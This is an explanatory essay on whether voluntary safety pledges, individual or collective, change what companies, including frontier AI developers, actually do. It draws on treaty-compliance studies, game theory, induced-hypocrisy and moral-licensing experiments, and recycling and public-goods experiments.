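# Do public safety pledges change what companies do, and do collective pledges work better than individual ones?

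## What a safety pledge is, and how to tell whether it changed anything

A safety pledge is a company's public promise to do or not do something to prevent harm. Chemical makers have pledged to cut toxic emissions, soy traders to stop buying soy grown on newly cleared rainforest land, and banks to bring the emissions they finance down to net zero. No law requires these pledges, and usually nobody can sue a company for breaking one.

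Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many pledges since 2023. Several publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When they release a new model, they usually publish a system card (some companies say "model card"), a report on what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards it added.

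An individual pledge is one that a company makes on its own, whatever others do. For example, a developer might announce that outside testers will get two weeks with every new model before release. A collective pledge is one that several companies make together, on one text, and it can be parallel, conditional or jointly monitored. Often it is parallel, meaning that each company promises the same thing and stays bound even if another defaults. The eight promises that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 were parallel. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the signers meant to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force. A conditional pledge binds a company only if named others do the same, as in "we will pause training for six months if our two largest rivals do." Under a jointly monitored pledge, the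 signers let a common body check all of them. For example, five companies might hire one auditor, open their test records to it and let it publish who fell short. A conditional pledge can also be jointly monitored, and probably should be, since a company can hardly act on a condition it cannot check.

### Follow-through and effect

Follow-through is whether a company did what it promised. A pledge's effect is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the pledge, and nobody observes the latter. If a company promises what it already planned to do, it can keep its pledge fully without the pledge having any effect. A broken pledge can still have a large effect, for example if a developer promised to test ten models and tested six, but would otherwise have tested one.

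Scholars of international treaties ran into this problem well before anyone applied it to AI. Some had found that states mostly keep the treaties they sign, with very little enforcement, and inferred that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose their treaties and may choose ones that require little change. They compare this to a school board member who attends orchestra concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a district that has cut nothing. She counts about as many mistakes in each and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that orchestras choose their own programmes and hers may have switched to easier pieces. Downs and his co-authors therefore ask about a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they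 would have done without it. Perfect compliance with a shallow promise is weak evidence that the promise changed behaviour or that enforcement is unnecessary.

Here is an invented case with numbers. Ten AI developers sign a pledge to test their models before release, and ten others decline.

| | Testing before the pledge | Testing a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten signers | 7 | 8 | +1 |
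| Ten non-signers | 3 | 4 | +1 |

Follow-through is now 80% among the signers and 40% among the non-signers, the same 40-point gap as before anybody signed, because each group gained exactly one company. The signers can truthfully announce their 80%, and a journalist who compares only the current figures may well credit the pledge with the whole gap. The standard way to account for the earlier gap is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among the non-signers from the change among the signers and treats the remainder as the estimated effect. Here that is (8 − 7) − (4 − 3), which is zero.

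The 40 points come from selection, which happens when the companies that sign already behave better, or worse, than those that don't. In the example, the careful companies signed. The reverse also seems to happen. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides compared more than 30,000 firms and found that those outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7% better than those inside, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008). Membership may have made firms complacent, or firms with poor records may have joined to improve their image, and we can't tell which from the raw gap alone.

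Difference-in-differences corrects for selection only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge, and we can't tell from the four numbers in the table whether they would have. With ten companies in each group, one company acting differently would also move the estimate by ten percentage points. This makes the method hard to rely on in an industry with as few companies as frontier AI.

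The choice of the "before" date matters too. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states promise not to restrict ordinary payments to foreigners. Beth Simmons had earlier found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose such restrictions, even after adjusting for the differences between states that she could measure. But von Stein found that the share of states with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% beginning about four years before they signed, and that in those years future signatories already behaved much like states that had signed. The Fund usually urged members to sign once their restrictions were gone. After a statistical correction for motives that can't be measured directly, von Stein concluded that the treaty itself did little to constrain states.

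*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply published the same year, accepted that selection was a real problem but disputed the correction, and noted that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. Company pledges are ambiguous in the same way. One developer might spend a year building a testing team so that it can sign a pledge, while another might already have a team for commercial reasons and sign because doing so required no further work. Their records would look identical from outside, even though the prospect of the pledge changed only what the first company did.

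The comparison group can also distort the estimate. Matisoff (2015) argues that voluntary environmental programmes may spread better practice to firms that never joined, and may shift what counts as normal in an industry, without the usual statistical methods detecting it. Suppose the fourth non-signer in the table began testing because the pledge had made testing look ordinary. The pledge would have changed something, but the estimate would still be zero. Overestimates may be more common overall, though. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* cites missing data, doubtful credibility and self-selection as reasons for a tendency to overstate what such programmes achieve.

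Even follow-through is hard to score, because companies write their own pledges and can rewrite them. Say a developer promises in March to test every model before release. In October it amends the text to "every model substantially more capable than our last", and in November it releases an untested model that it considers a minor update. The release complies with the amended pledge but breaks the original one. It is fairer to judge the developer by the wording that other people had begun to rely on, so an evaluator needs dated copies of the pledge. The evaluator should also count an amendment shortly before a deadline as conduct in its own right. Some revisions are honest, such as dropping a test that everybody knows is obsolete.

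A pledge can also be worded so narrowly from the start that it requires no change. The White House text of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so a company that stayed behind that frontier could keep the pledge without doing anything differently.

### How a pledge could change conduct, and how it could fail

A promise without legal force may change what a company does partly because people who have publicly advocated a standard may want to live up to it. Psychologists have tried to provoke this wish in experiments by reminding people of their own lapses. It is unclear how far this applies to companies, since the executive who signed a pledge may have left by the time it becomes hard to keep.

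Concern for reputation can make a signatory keep a pledge even if its conscience would not. Simmons argues that a state that signs Article VIII raises expectations, and then harms its reputation if it disappoints them. This only works if outsiders can see the breach. American companies often announce that they will buy back their own shares, but until 2004 they did not have to disclose whether they had done so. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open* (2007) tracked 365 buyback programmes announced in 2004, after the US securities regulator began to demand quarterly figures, and found that companies were more likely than before to complete them. The result fits the idea that companies keep promises more often when outsiders can check them, though this is a before-and-after comparison and other things about 2004 may have favoured buybacks.

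Staff and investors, who are closer to the company, can do some of the checking. An engineer who took the job partly because of a pledge can quote it in a meeting or resign over it, and a shareholder can ask why a promised report never appeared. A pledge might also influence a company's rivals, by persuading them that they can be careful too without falling behind. Only this effect on rivals gives a clear reason to expect collective pledges to work better than individual ones.

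Pledges probably fail most often through decoupling, in which a company publicly adopts a policy without changing its daily practice. Share buybacks are convenient for studying this because the announcement and the purchases are separate events. A buyback plan states how many shares the company means to repurchase but not when, so managers can announce a plan and then buy a small fraction of the shares, or none. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed large US corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when investors were pressing for more control over managers. It found decoupling more likely where top executives had power over their boards, and where influential people in the firm had reason to know that a company could get away with it. Investors did not reliably punish it. In earlier work on other governance policies, the same researchers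 had found that share prices could keep their gains even when the company never put the policy into practice.

Decoupling may be worse than making no pledge. Westphal and Zajac suggest that announcing a plan may relieve the pressure for other changes, such as replacing the managers. A pledge may also lead to moral licensing, in which people use a good deed or statement as an excuse for worse conduct later.

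A whole industry can also relieve pressure by pledging just enough to forestall a law. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* observes that most voluntary programmes deal with pollutants that governments have not yet regulated and may struggle to obtain the legal authority to regulate. This evidence is ambiguous, because the same pattern would appear whether pledges kept laws away or filled gaps that no law was going to fill. If pledges kept a law away, their effect should be measured against what that law would have achieved, and a pledge that modestly improved conduct could still have left the public worse off.

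### When promising together should help

The case for collective pledges depends on what each company believes about the others. We can make this argument precise with a simple game in which two companies each choose to be careful or to race. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff, and the second is company B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
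| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A does best to be careful as well (4 against 3). If B races, A does best to race (2 against 0). Both being careful and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and A's choice depends on the probability p that it gives to B being careful. Being careful gives A 4p on average, while racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so being careful is better only if p is above 2/3. A company that puts the chance at one half will race, even though it would prefer both to be careful. If a pledge by B raises A's estimate to 80%, being careful gives A 3.2 and racing gives it 2.8, so A switches to being careful without any enforcement.

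One objection is that B would make the pledge even if it intended to race. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that in games like this one, a player who intends to race still gains if the other is careful (3 instead of 2), so it has a reason to promise care falsely. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a promise. It is "self-committing" if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to carry it out. It is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The promise of care is self-committing but not self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin accepted that Aumann's argument had force but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

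Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, who played for small sums with anonymous partners who changed from round to round. One of his games is the game above on a different scale (90, 50, 80 and 70 pesetas in place of 4, 0, 3 and 2). Contrary to Aumann's reasoning, 90% of choices were cooperative when one player could first send a written note of intent, compared with 40% without notes. Both players cooperated in 84% of pairings with notes, up from 21% without them.

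*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) reports a variant in which the sender had to choose an action before writing the note, and everyone knew it. Senders and receivers cooperated only 52% of the time after a cooperative note, and the overall results were statistically indistinguishable from play without notes. A company that pledges to be careful after fixing its launch date is closer to this variant.

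The other qualification is that promises both sides make at once, as in a collective pledge, seem to work best when nobody profits from a false promise. Charness summarises two experiments on such promises. In the first, a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain by misleading the other. Players reached the best outcome in 90% of cases with two-way messages, 53% with one-way messages and none without messages. In the second, a game of Aumann's type, such a player could gain by misleading the other. Two-way messages raised cooperative choices only from 19% to 42%, although players announced cooperation 81% of the time.

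If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing earns 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which exceeds 4p for every possible value of p. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and a company that believes its rival's pledge can exploit it by racing. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, with different payoffs, in which 79% of the notes promised cooperation but only 10% of the choices were cooperative. This result does not always hold, since Farrell and Rabin mention studies in which people treat a prisoner's dilemma as if mutual cooperation carried its own reward, but it would be unwise to base a safety policy on the exceptions.

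Suppose breaking the pledge carries a penalty, so that any signer that races loses an amount f. If f is below 1, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. If f is between 1 and 2, the game has the same structure as the first one, and care is worthwhile once p exceeds 2 − f. A penalty of 1.5, for example, lowers the threshold to one half. If f is above 2, care is the better choice even against a rival that races.

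Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, developed a fuller model of an AI race. Skipping precautions makes a team faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If skipping them makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the model has three zones. When the risk of disaster is below about 33%, speed is collectively better. Above about 78%, teams choose caution on their own. In between, each team races even though all would do better with caution. Punishing every risk-taker helps in the middle zone but does harm in the low-risk one. Han and colleagues instead let two teams agree in advance to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. A team that accepts and then cuts corners is slowed down by its rival or an outside institution, while a team that declines may race freely. This arrangement produced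 socially beneficial outcomes in every zone they modelled. However, it assumes that breaches are discovered, which may not happen when rivals have secret laboratories.

A more ambitious promise also needs a larger penalty for breaking it. In a worked example by Downs and colleagues, two states start with tariffs of 100% and retaliate against any breach of a treaty to lower them. Two periods of retaliation are enough to uphold a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot uphold a cut of more than about 37%.

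## Experiments in which people advocate a standard and then recall breaking it

Induced hypocrisy is a procedure in which psychologists get people to notice that they don't practise what they preach. A participant advocates a standard she already accepts, for example by signing a poster that urges others to save water, and then recalls times when she broke it. Researchers then check whether she behaves better than people who took only one of these steps or neither. A company that pledges to test its models and then ships an untested one is in a similar position, so these experiments may offer evidence on whether confronting it with the lapse would help.

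The procedure comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that holding two clashing beliefs is unpleasant, somewhat like hunger or thirst, and that people try to get rid of the feeling. Elliot Aronson later argued that the theory makes its clearest predictions when people act against their self-image, as when someone who considers herself honest catches herself lying.

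In older dissonance experiments, people argued against their own view. Suppose a student who opposes higher tuition fees agrees, for little or no money, to write an essay in favour of them. She can't justify the essay by the pay or take it back, but she can decide that higher fees are not so bad. People in such experiments did come to believe what they had argued. In induced hypocrisy experiments, the student argues for something she already believes, so she has no particular reason to change her mind. What she says conflicts with her own past behaviour, and the most direct way to resolve the conflict is to behave better from now on.

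Researchers needed the new version because on many topics nobody holds an opposing opinion that could be changed. Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, note that practically everybody favours saving water, but not everybody does it. They cite an earlier study of 500 people, in which 94% approved of removing litter but only 2% picked up a piece the researcher had planted. Safety pledges are similar, since hardly any company argues against safety.

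### The condom and shower experiments

Aronson, Fried and Stone (1991), in *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms through the induction*, tried the procedure on college students. Every student wrote a speech in favour of always using condoms. Half then recorded the speech on video, believing that high school students would watch it in an AIDS prevention programme, while the other half only rehearsed their arguments. The researchers also reminded half of each group of times they had not used condoms. Students who made a video and recalled their lapses expressed a stronger intention to increase their condom use than the other three groups did.

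These were only stated intentions, and a student who has just recorded an AIDS video may well give the answer she thinks the researchers want. Jeff Stone and colleagues (1994) therefore ran the same four conditions and then offered the students heavily discounted condoms. According to Dickerson and colleagues, 83% of the students who had taken both steps bought some, a significantly larger share than in any other group. But when other researchers repeated the procedure with 171 undergraduates and asked about their sexual behaviour a month later, those who had taken both steps reported no greater drop in risk than the rest.

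Showers are easier to observe. During a drought, a researcher posing as a member of the water conservation office at the University of California at Santa Cruz stopped 80 women on their way from the pool to the showers. Some answered a short survey, with questions such as whether they always turned the water off while soaping up. Others printed their names on a flyer that told people to take shorter showers and ended "IF I CAN DO IT, SO CAN YOU!" A third group did both, starting with the survey, and the rest did neither. A second researcher, who did not know which group each woman was in, was already in the open shower room with a waterproof stopwatch to time the showers.

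| Group (20 women each) | Average shower | Standard deviation | Turned water off while soaping or shampooing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 302 seconds | 142 | 7 of 20 |
| Survey only | 248 seconds | 146 | 14 of 20 |
| Flyer only | 241 seconds | 104 | 14 of 20 |
| Survey and flyer | 221 seconds | 101 | 14 of 20 |

The women who did both the survey and the flyer showered for 81 seconds (27%) less than those who did neither, a statistically significant difference. They did not differ significantly from the women who did only one. If hypocrisy has an effect of its own, doing both should shorten showers by more than the two separate effects added together. The survey alone cut about 54 seconds and the flyer alone about 61, a total of roughly 114 before rounding, but doing both cut only 81. The same number of women turned the water off in all three treated groups.

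The experiment was far too small to tell whether hypocrisy had an extra effect. With shower times this variable, researchers would need roughly 300 women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 28-second difference between "both" and "survey only". Dickerson and colleagues suggest that the survey and the flyer may each have aroused some mild hypocrisy. They also concede that they can't rule out the possibility that the women were simply thinking about water. Stanford SPARQ's *Revealing Hypocrisy Boosts Water Conservation*, a popular summary, gives the shower times but omits that doing both was not significantly better than doing one.

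In both the original condom experiment and the shower experiment, the reminder of past lapses came before the public statement, although researchers now usually describe the statement as coming first. That description is closer to the situation of a company, which pledges first and breaks the pledge later.

### Whether both steps matter

*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 29 published and nine unpublished studies. People who went through the procedure had stronger intentions and better behaviour than people in control groups. Recalling lapses could improve both even without advocacy, which fits the shower results. Discomfort is supposed to drive the effect, but few studies had measured it, so it remained unclear whether people feel any.

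The finding about recall fits a larger body of experiments in which people do, remember or imagine something bad and then get a chance to do something good. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 132 results from experiments that began with a bad act, with 14,443 participants. In those that measured good behaviour afterwards, the bad act raised it by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. There was no reliable sign that a bad act leads to further bad acts. Participants did not need to advocate a standard first, so a critic who reminds a company of a lapse might in principle have some influence even if the company has made no pledge.

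Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2024), in *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?*, give some reason to think that advocacy helps when it makes the standard strongly salient. They compared 16 studies in which the advocacy step did this with 19 in which it made the standard only weakly salient. In the first group, advocating the standard and then recalling lapses had a moderate effect compared with either doing nothing or recalling lapses alone. In the second group, the effect was small or not statistically significant. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since this was a comparison between studies and not an experiment. Still, if the pattern carries over to companies, a pledge that a chief executive has argued for in speeches should be easier to appeal to later than one that a lawyer added to an annual report.

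Psychologists also disagree about why the procedure works. The traditional explanation is that recalling a lapse threatens people's view of themselves as having integrity, while a newer one is that people notice a gap between their behaviour and a social norm. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect* reports five studies, with 774 participants in total, that tested the newer explanation. The procedure worked better on people who believed more strongly in the norm, and in the last two studies, participants' perception that they had departed from the norm helped explain the change in their behaviour. In *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, a related experiment on discrimination, participants had stronger intentions to act when the procedure invoked both what most people approve of and what most people do.

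If self-image explains the effect, a pledge should mainly bind the people who made it. If norms explain more of it, a pledge could also influence an executive who joined later and never signed, provided he thinks the rest of the industry regards testing as normal. That would favour collective pledges, because fifteen signatures are better evidence of what an industry expects than one. A person can care about both, and the five studies don't rule out a role for self-image.

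It is unclear how well these findings will hold up. The discrimination experiment and the shower experiment thirty years before it each divided 80 people among four conditions. Results from small experiments vary widely by chance, and if journals prefer striking results, the average effect in published studies will be too large. Only nine of the 38 studies that Priolo and colleagues included were unpublished. Nobody seems to have run a large preregistered replication of induced hypocrisy, in which the researchers fix their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

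Studies that measure only intentions probably overstate how much the procedure changes behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had raised people's intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations. Behaviour changed by 0.36 standard deviations, a little over half as much.

### Good deeds as an excuse

A pledge might also make conduct worse through moral licensing. In the experiment that made the idea famous, Monin and Miller (2001) let some participants reject openly prejudiced statements, and those participants then expressed more discriminatory attitudes in a hypothetical hiring task. Similarly, an AI developer that had just signed a safety pledge might feel entitled to skip a test.

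The evidence for licensing is weaker than it first appeared. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for publication bias and got estimates of −0.05 and 0.18, depending on the method. A large multi-site replication of Monin and Miller's work still found the effect, but at 0.15 instead of the original 0.87.

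Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, replicated a random sample of licensing studies. They preregistered each replication and used samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Of the 25 findings compared, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% showed consistency (a good deed followed by more good behaviour) and 72% showed neither. The typical original study had only about an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in its replication. Replicating induced hypocrisy studies in the same way would quite possibly produce smaller effects too.

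All of these replications took place online, where participants are mostly unobserved. Rotella, Jung and colleagues argue in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) that this hides the effect. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found an average effect of 0.65 when somebody was explicitly watching and 0.13 when nobody was. After correction for publication bias, the observed effect fell to 0.51 and the unobserved effect to about zero. They speculate that people who have shown others that they are good can behave slightly worse without losing their reputation.

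This matters for pledges because they are public. If Rotella and colleagues are right, the failed online replications offer little reassurance, and a company that has impressed an audience with its pledge may be at some risk of licensing. But the estimate of 0.51 is uncertain, because it is based on 11 results from 546 participants and its plausible range is zero to 0.79.

The effect of a good deed may also depend on the kind of behaviour that follows. Ferguson and colleagues ran a second analysis of 217 results from experiments that began with a good deed. They found reliable licensing only where researchers measured bad behaviour afterwards (0.25 standard deviations), and reliable consistency only in "foot-in-the-door" experiments, in which people agree to a small charitable request and then receive a larger one (0.44). In one of these, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive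 were more likely to sign up to give blood. Their agreement was fairly close to a pledge, since promoting a blood drive is a form of advocacy. If companies behaved the same way, a developer that had promised to publish some test results might agree more readily to publish others, but might still feel freer to cut corners elsewhere. Ferguson and colleagues caution that no current theory readily explains this pattern.

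### Private reminders and public exposure

Even the ordinary procedure can make people behave worse. *The Hypocrisy Trap* (Hallsworth, 2025) describes an experiment with shoppers in Paris. Those who signed a poster against plastic bags and then recalled times they had used them took more bags at the checkout than those who only signed.

People who recall breaking a standard they advocated, such as avoiding plastic bags, can ease their discomfort by behaving better. They can also ease it by denying that the lapse counts, making an excuse, or deciding that plastic bags don't matter very much, but none of these reduces the number of bags they use. Psychologists know little about how people choose among these responses. *Consistent or inconsistent?*, a paper on environmental behaviour, noted that no study had yet applied this procedure to observe which rationalisations people use.

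Hallsworth advises having people advocate the standard in public but reminding them of their lapses in private. Public advocacy ties the standard to their self-image and signals it to others, but exposing their lapses in public lowers their status, so they are likely to defend themselves. He thinks the procedure works when people feel guilt but backfires when they feel shame. In support, he cites an Australian study in which a hypocrisy message reduced phone use while driving more when delivered online than face to face.

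Public exposure may also backfire because a person who defends her lapse in front of an audience is arguing for a weaker standard than the one she started with. If the older dissonance experiments are a guide, she may come to believe her own defence. A private reminder gives her less occasion to defend the lapse.

Privacy probably isn't enough, though. The Paris shoppers still took more bags, even though nobody seems to have exposed them to anyone beyond the researchers. Public advocacy isn't always an advantage either. *The Double-Edged Sword of Ethical Nudges* reports a field experiment with 1,377 consumers, run with an energy provider that wanted them to sign up for an energy-saving app. Reminding people of their hypocrisy made them want to be good environmental citizens, but it also made them resist changing their habits. Which reaction prevailed depended on whether they had advocated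 in public or in private, and on whether they tended to think in abstract or concrete terms. The main outcome was again an intention, here to adopt the app. Registrations rose during the experiment, but the researchers could not trace them to particular groups.

The effect may also be brief. Hallsworth describes a study in Vietnam in which children watched a video about sugar, recorded a summary of its message for children at other schools, and then chose a milk drink. They picked sweetened milk less often than children who had watched a video about transport, but more of them went back to sweetened milk when they filled out a 15-minute questionnaire before choosing. In other settings, the effects of public promises can last much longer. Dickerson and colleagues cite research by Michael Pallak and others in which a public commitment led people to use less energy for six months or more. Stone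 told Hallsworth that induced hypocrisy may be most valuable as a "teachable moment", and that other measures are then needed to make the change last.

### From persons to companies

All of these experiments tested individuals, and there seems to be no experiment that tested the procedure on a company. Hallsworth recommends it to organisations, but for use on people, including their own employees.

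In the experiments, one person advocates the standard, recalls the lapse and decides what to do next, usually within minutes. The closest business equivalent may be a very small company. For example, the founder of a 20-person AI developer might publicly urge all developers to let outsiders test new models. On the morning of a release decision, her safety lead privately asks her to list the models she shipped without outside tests. She remembers two, and she can postpone what would be the third that afternoon.

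At a large developer, these roles belong to different people. For example, a policy director might draft the pledge and the chief executive might announce it at a summit. A year later, a journalist discovers that a promised report is missing. The head of product, who may never have advocated the pledge, then decides whether to delay the next launch until the report is ready. The chief executive might feel guilty, but the procedure changes conduct only if that guilt influences the person who sets the launch date. If social norms drive the effect, the head of product might respond too, provided he thinks his peers expect such reports.

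Companies are also reminded of their lapses differently. The women at the pool told the researcher about their own long showers, so they had nothing to dispute, but a company usually hears about its lapse from a critic and can argue about what the pledge meant. Hallsworth recommends choosing a recent lapse that matches the advocated standard exactly and has no extenuating circumstances. Company pledges are often so vague that such a lapse is hard to find.

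A developer that delays a model may lose customers or investors, whereas the swimmers lost nothing by taking shorter showers and Stone's students could buy condoms at a large discount. The women in the shower experiment had also all just said that they favoured saving water, but a company may sign a pledge that its managers never much believed in. For both reasons, the effect is likely to be weaker on a company than on a swimmer.

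Researchers could test this directly by taking several hundred companies that have signed the same environmental pledge, choosing half at random, and privately asking the chief executive of each chosen company to list where it has fallen short. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in follow-through from 50% to 65%, they would need about 170 companies in each group. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than that, so the evidence on how they respond to a reminder has to come from individual cases. In most of those cases, the reminder was public.

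## Experiments comparing group pledges with individual ones

Very few experiments have compared people who make a promise alone with people who make the same promise as a group. Those few studied habits such as recycling, where nobody loses anything if the neighbours don't join in. Rival companies are in a different position, because each may profit from the others' caution. Many experiments recreate that position, but they usually compare a group pledge with no pledge at all. Evidence on whether companies should promise together therefore has to come from these two sets of experiments, though neither tests the question directly.

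### Recycling and saving energy

Wang and Katzev (1990), in *Group Commitment and Resource Conservation*, studied 87 students in a college dormitory in Portland, Oregon. Some students each signed a form promising to recycle paper for four weeks, while others signed one form as a group. A third set made no promise but received coupons for local businesses in any week when more than half of their group recycled. The rest got only pamphlets and recycling bags. The researchers kept measuring recycling for three weeks after the pledges and coupons ended.

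| | Recycling during the four weeks | Still recycling significantly more than the information-only students afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pledge | 67% | Yes |
| Coupons | 54% | No |
| Group pledge | 48% | No |
| Information only | 9% | |

The percentages seem to describe how often students recycled. Wang and Katzev found that the students with pledges or coupons recycled three to five times as much paper as the students who received only information.

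The individual pledge appeared to work better and last longer than the group pledge. But each condition had only about 22 students, and students who sign as a group influence each other, so the group pledge may have been tested on only a few independent groups. In the last three weeks, only the individual pledgers were still clearly ahead of the students who had made no pledge, which doesn't show that they did significantly better than the group pledgers.

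The other experiment, in a retirement home, was more encouraging for group pledges. Wang and Katzev first gave 24 residents information about recycling and weighed the paper they recycled for four weeks. The residents then signed a four-week group pledge, and the weight rose by 47%. It stayed at that level for four more weeks, although the residents knew the pledge had expired. There was no comparison group, so they may just have been getting used to recycling. Still, the researchers had expected a group pledge to work there because the residents were close-knit, and it seems plausible that group pledges last longer among people who care what the other signers think of them.

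One explanation for why pledges work suggests that individual ones should work better. *Energy Saving in Office Buildings* explains that people who believe they freely chose to make a pledge infer that its goal must matter to them, and then want to act consistently. A student who signed because her whole corridor was signing may be less likely to make that inference. However, *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, a meta-analysis, found that goals worked better when people set them publicly and as a group.

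*Commitment and Energy Conservation* (Pallak, Cook and Sullivan, 1980) compared public and private pledges by individuals. The researchers contacted 212 homeowners, and only ten refused to take part or to sign a release form. In twenty-minute visits to homes in Iowa City, the researchers explained ways to save energy. They told some residents that their names would be made public with the results, and promised others anonymity. Gas and electricity use rose less among the public pledgers than among either the private pledgers or a control group, and the difference persisted. Selection can't easily explain the difference, because the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random.

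Shippee and Gregory (1982), in *Public Commitment and Energy Conservation*, ran a similar experiment with actual companies, which is rare. They randomly divided 23 small firms in Jackson, Michigan, into three groups and gave all of them an energy audit and advice. Newspaper advertisements named the firms in one group as participants in a conservation programme, and for a second group also gave the amount of energy saved. Shippee and Gregory expected the firms with published savings to do best, but the firms that were merely named did better. With seven or eight firms per group, one factory that changed its working hours could have produced this result. The result still suggests that more publicity about performance won't automatically produce more effort.

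Larger reviews differ on how much pledges achieve. Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment and Behavior Change*, pooled environmental experiments that included a pledge. They called the results mixed but concluded that pledges change behaviour in both the short and the long term, especially compared with people who did nothing. *Norms, prices, and commitment*, a later review of field experiments on energy, concluded that pledges and goals have a very limited effect on energy use. One meta-analysis it covers found a small saving when somebody else set the goal and none when people set their own, as AI developers mostly do.

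Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues pooled randomised trials of many ways to change household behaviour, with about three million observations. The average effect while a programme lasted was 0.09 standard deviations, so about 54% of treated households would do better than the average untreated one. They found no evidence that the benefits continued afterwards. Recycling, which Wang and Katzev studied, responded better than most other behaviours, so their results may overstate what pledges would do elsewhere. The pooled trials covered much more than pledges, but they make it harder to believe that a signature alone has a large and lasting effect.

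### Promises that others can exploit

Researchers use the public-goods game to study situations in which each side can profit from the others' restraint. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* describes a simple version played for real money in Namibia. Each of four players has ten coins. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including those who put in nothing.

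| Players who put in all ten coins | Pot after doubling | Each contributor ends with | Each other player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 20 | |
| 3 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | | 10 |

Each coin a player puts in returns half a coin to her, so if she cares only about her own money, she should keep all ten whatever the others do. But if everyone does this, they each end with 10 coins instead of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma with more players, so cooperation is harder to sustain than in the two-company game, where each company preferred to be careful if its rival was. A purely selfish player would promise to contribute and then keep her coins, and the others would expect this and ignore her promise.

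In experiments, people cooperate much more when they can talk to each other. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009) pooled 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a far larger effect than those in the household trials. In an experiment reported in *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015), cooperation was 21% without communication and 77% when people could talk freely.

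Talking may lead people to cooperate by making them feel that they belong to one group, or by letting them promise each other to cooperate, which is closer to signing a pledge. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tried to separate these explanations by varying how much a person's cooperation helped the group. If talking works by making people care about the group, it should matter most when cooperating helps the group a lot. Talking increased cooperation whether cooperating helped the group a lot or a little, which suggests that people were keeping their promises. This is encouraging for pledges, since rival companies can exchange promises more easily than they can come to feel like one group.

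John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes (1988) let groups discuss a dilemma and noted which members promised to cooperate. Cooperation was much higher in groups where every member had promised. In the other groups, members who had promised were no more likely to cooperate than those who hadn't, and the number of others who had promised made no difference.

If this holds generally, a pledge signed by four out of five companies could be little better than no pledge. But nobody assigned groups to reach unanimity, so the groups in which everybody promised may have been more cooperative to begin with, which is the selection problem again. Signers can also sometimes gain without unanimity. In the table, three contributors end with 15 coins each, more than the 10 they would have if nobody contributed, even though the fourth player ends with 25. People may still refuse to contribute because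 they resent the free rider. A company might also refuse because a rival that stays out could take its customers and use the money to build the next model.

A pledge also works better if the person making it has to keep it. Chen and Komorita (1994), in *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma*, compared several kinds of pledge with no pledge in two experiments. Pledges raised cooperation, but the size of the increase depended on how binding they were. Chen and Komorita think group members can coordinate their expectations only if a pledge is at least partly binding.

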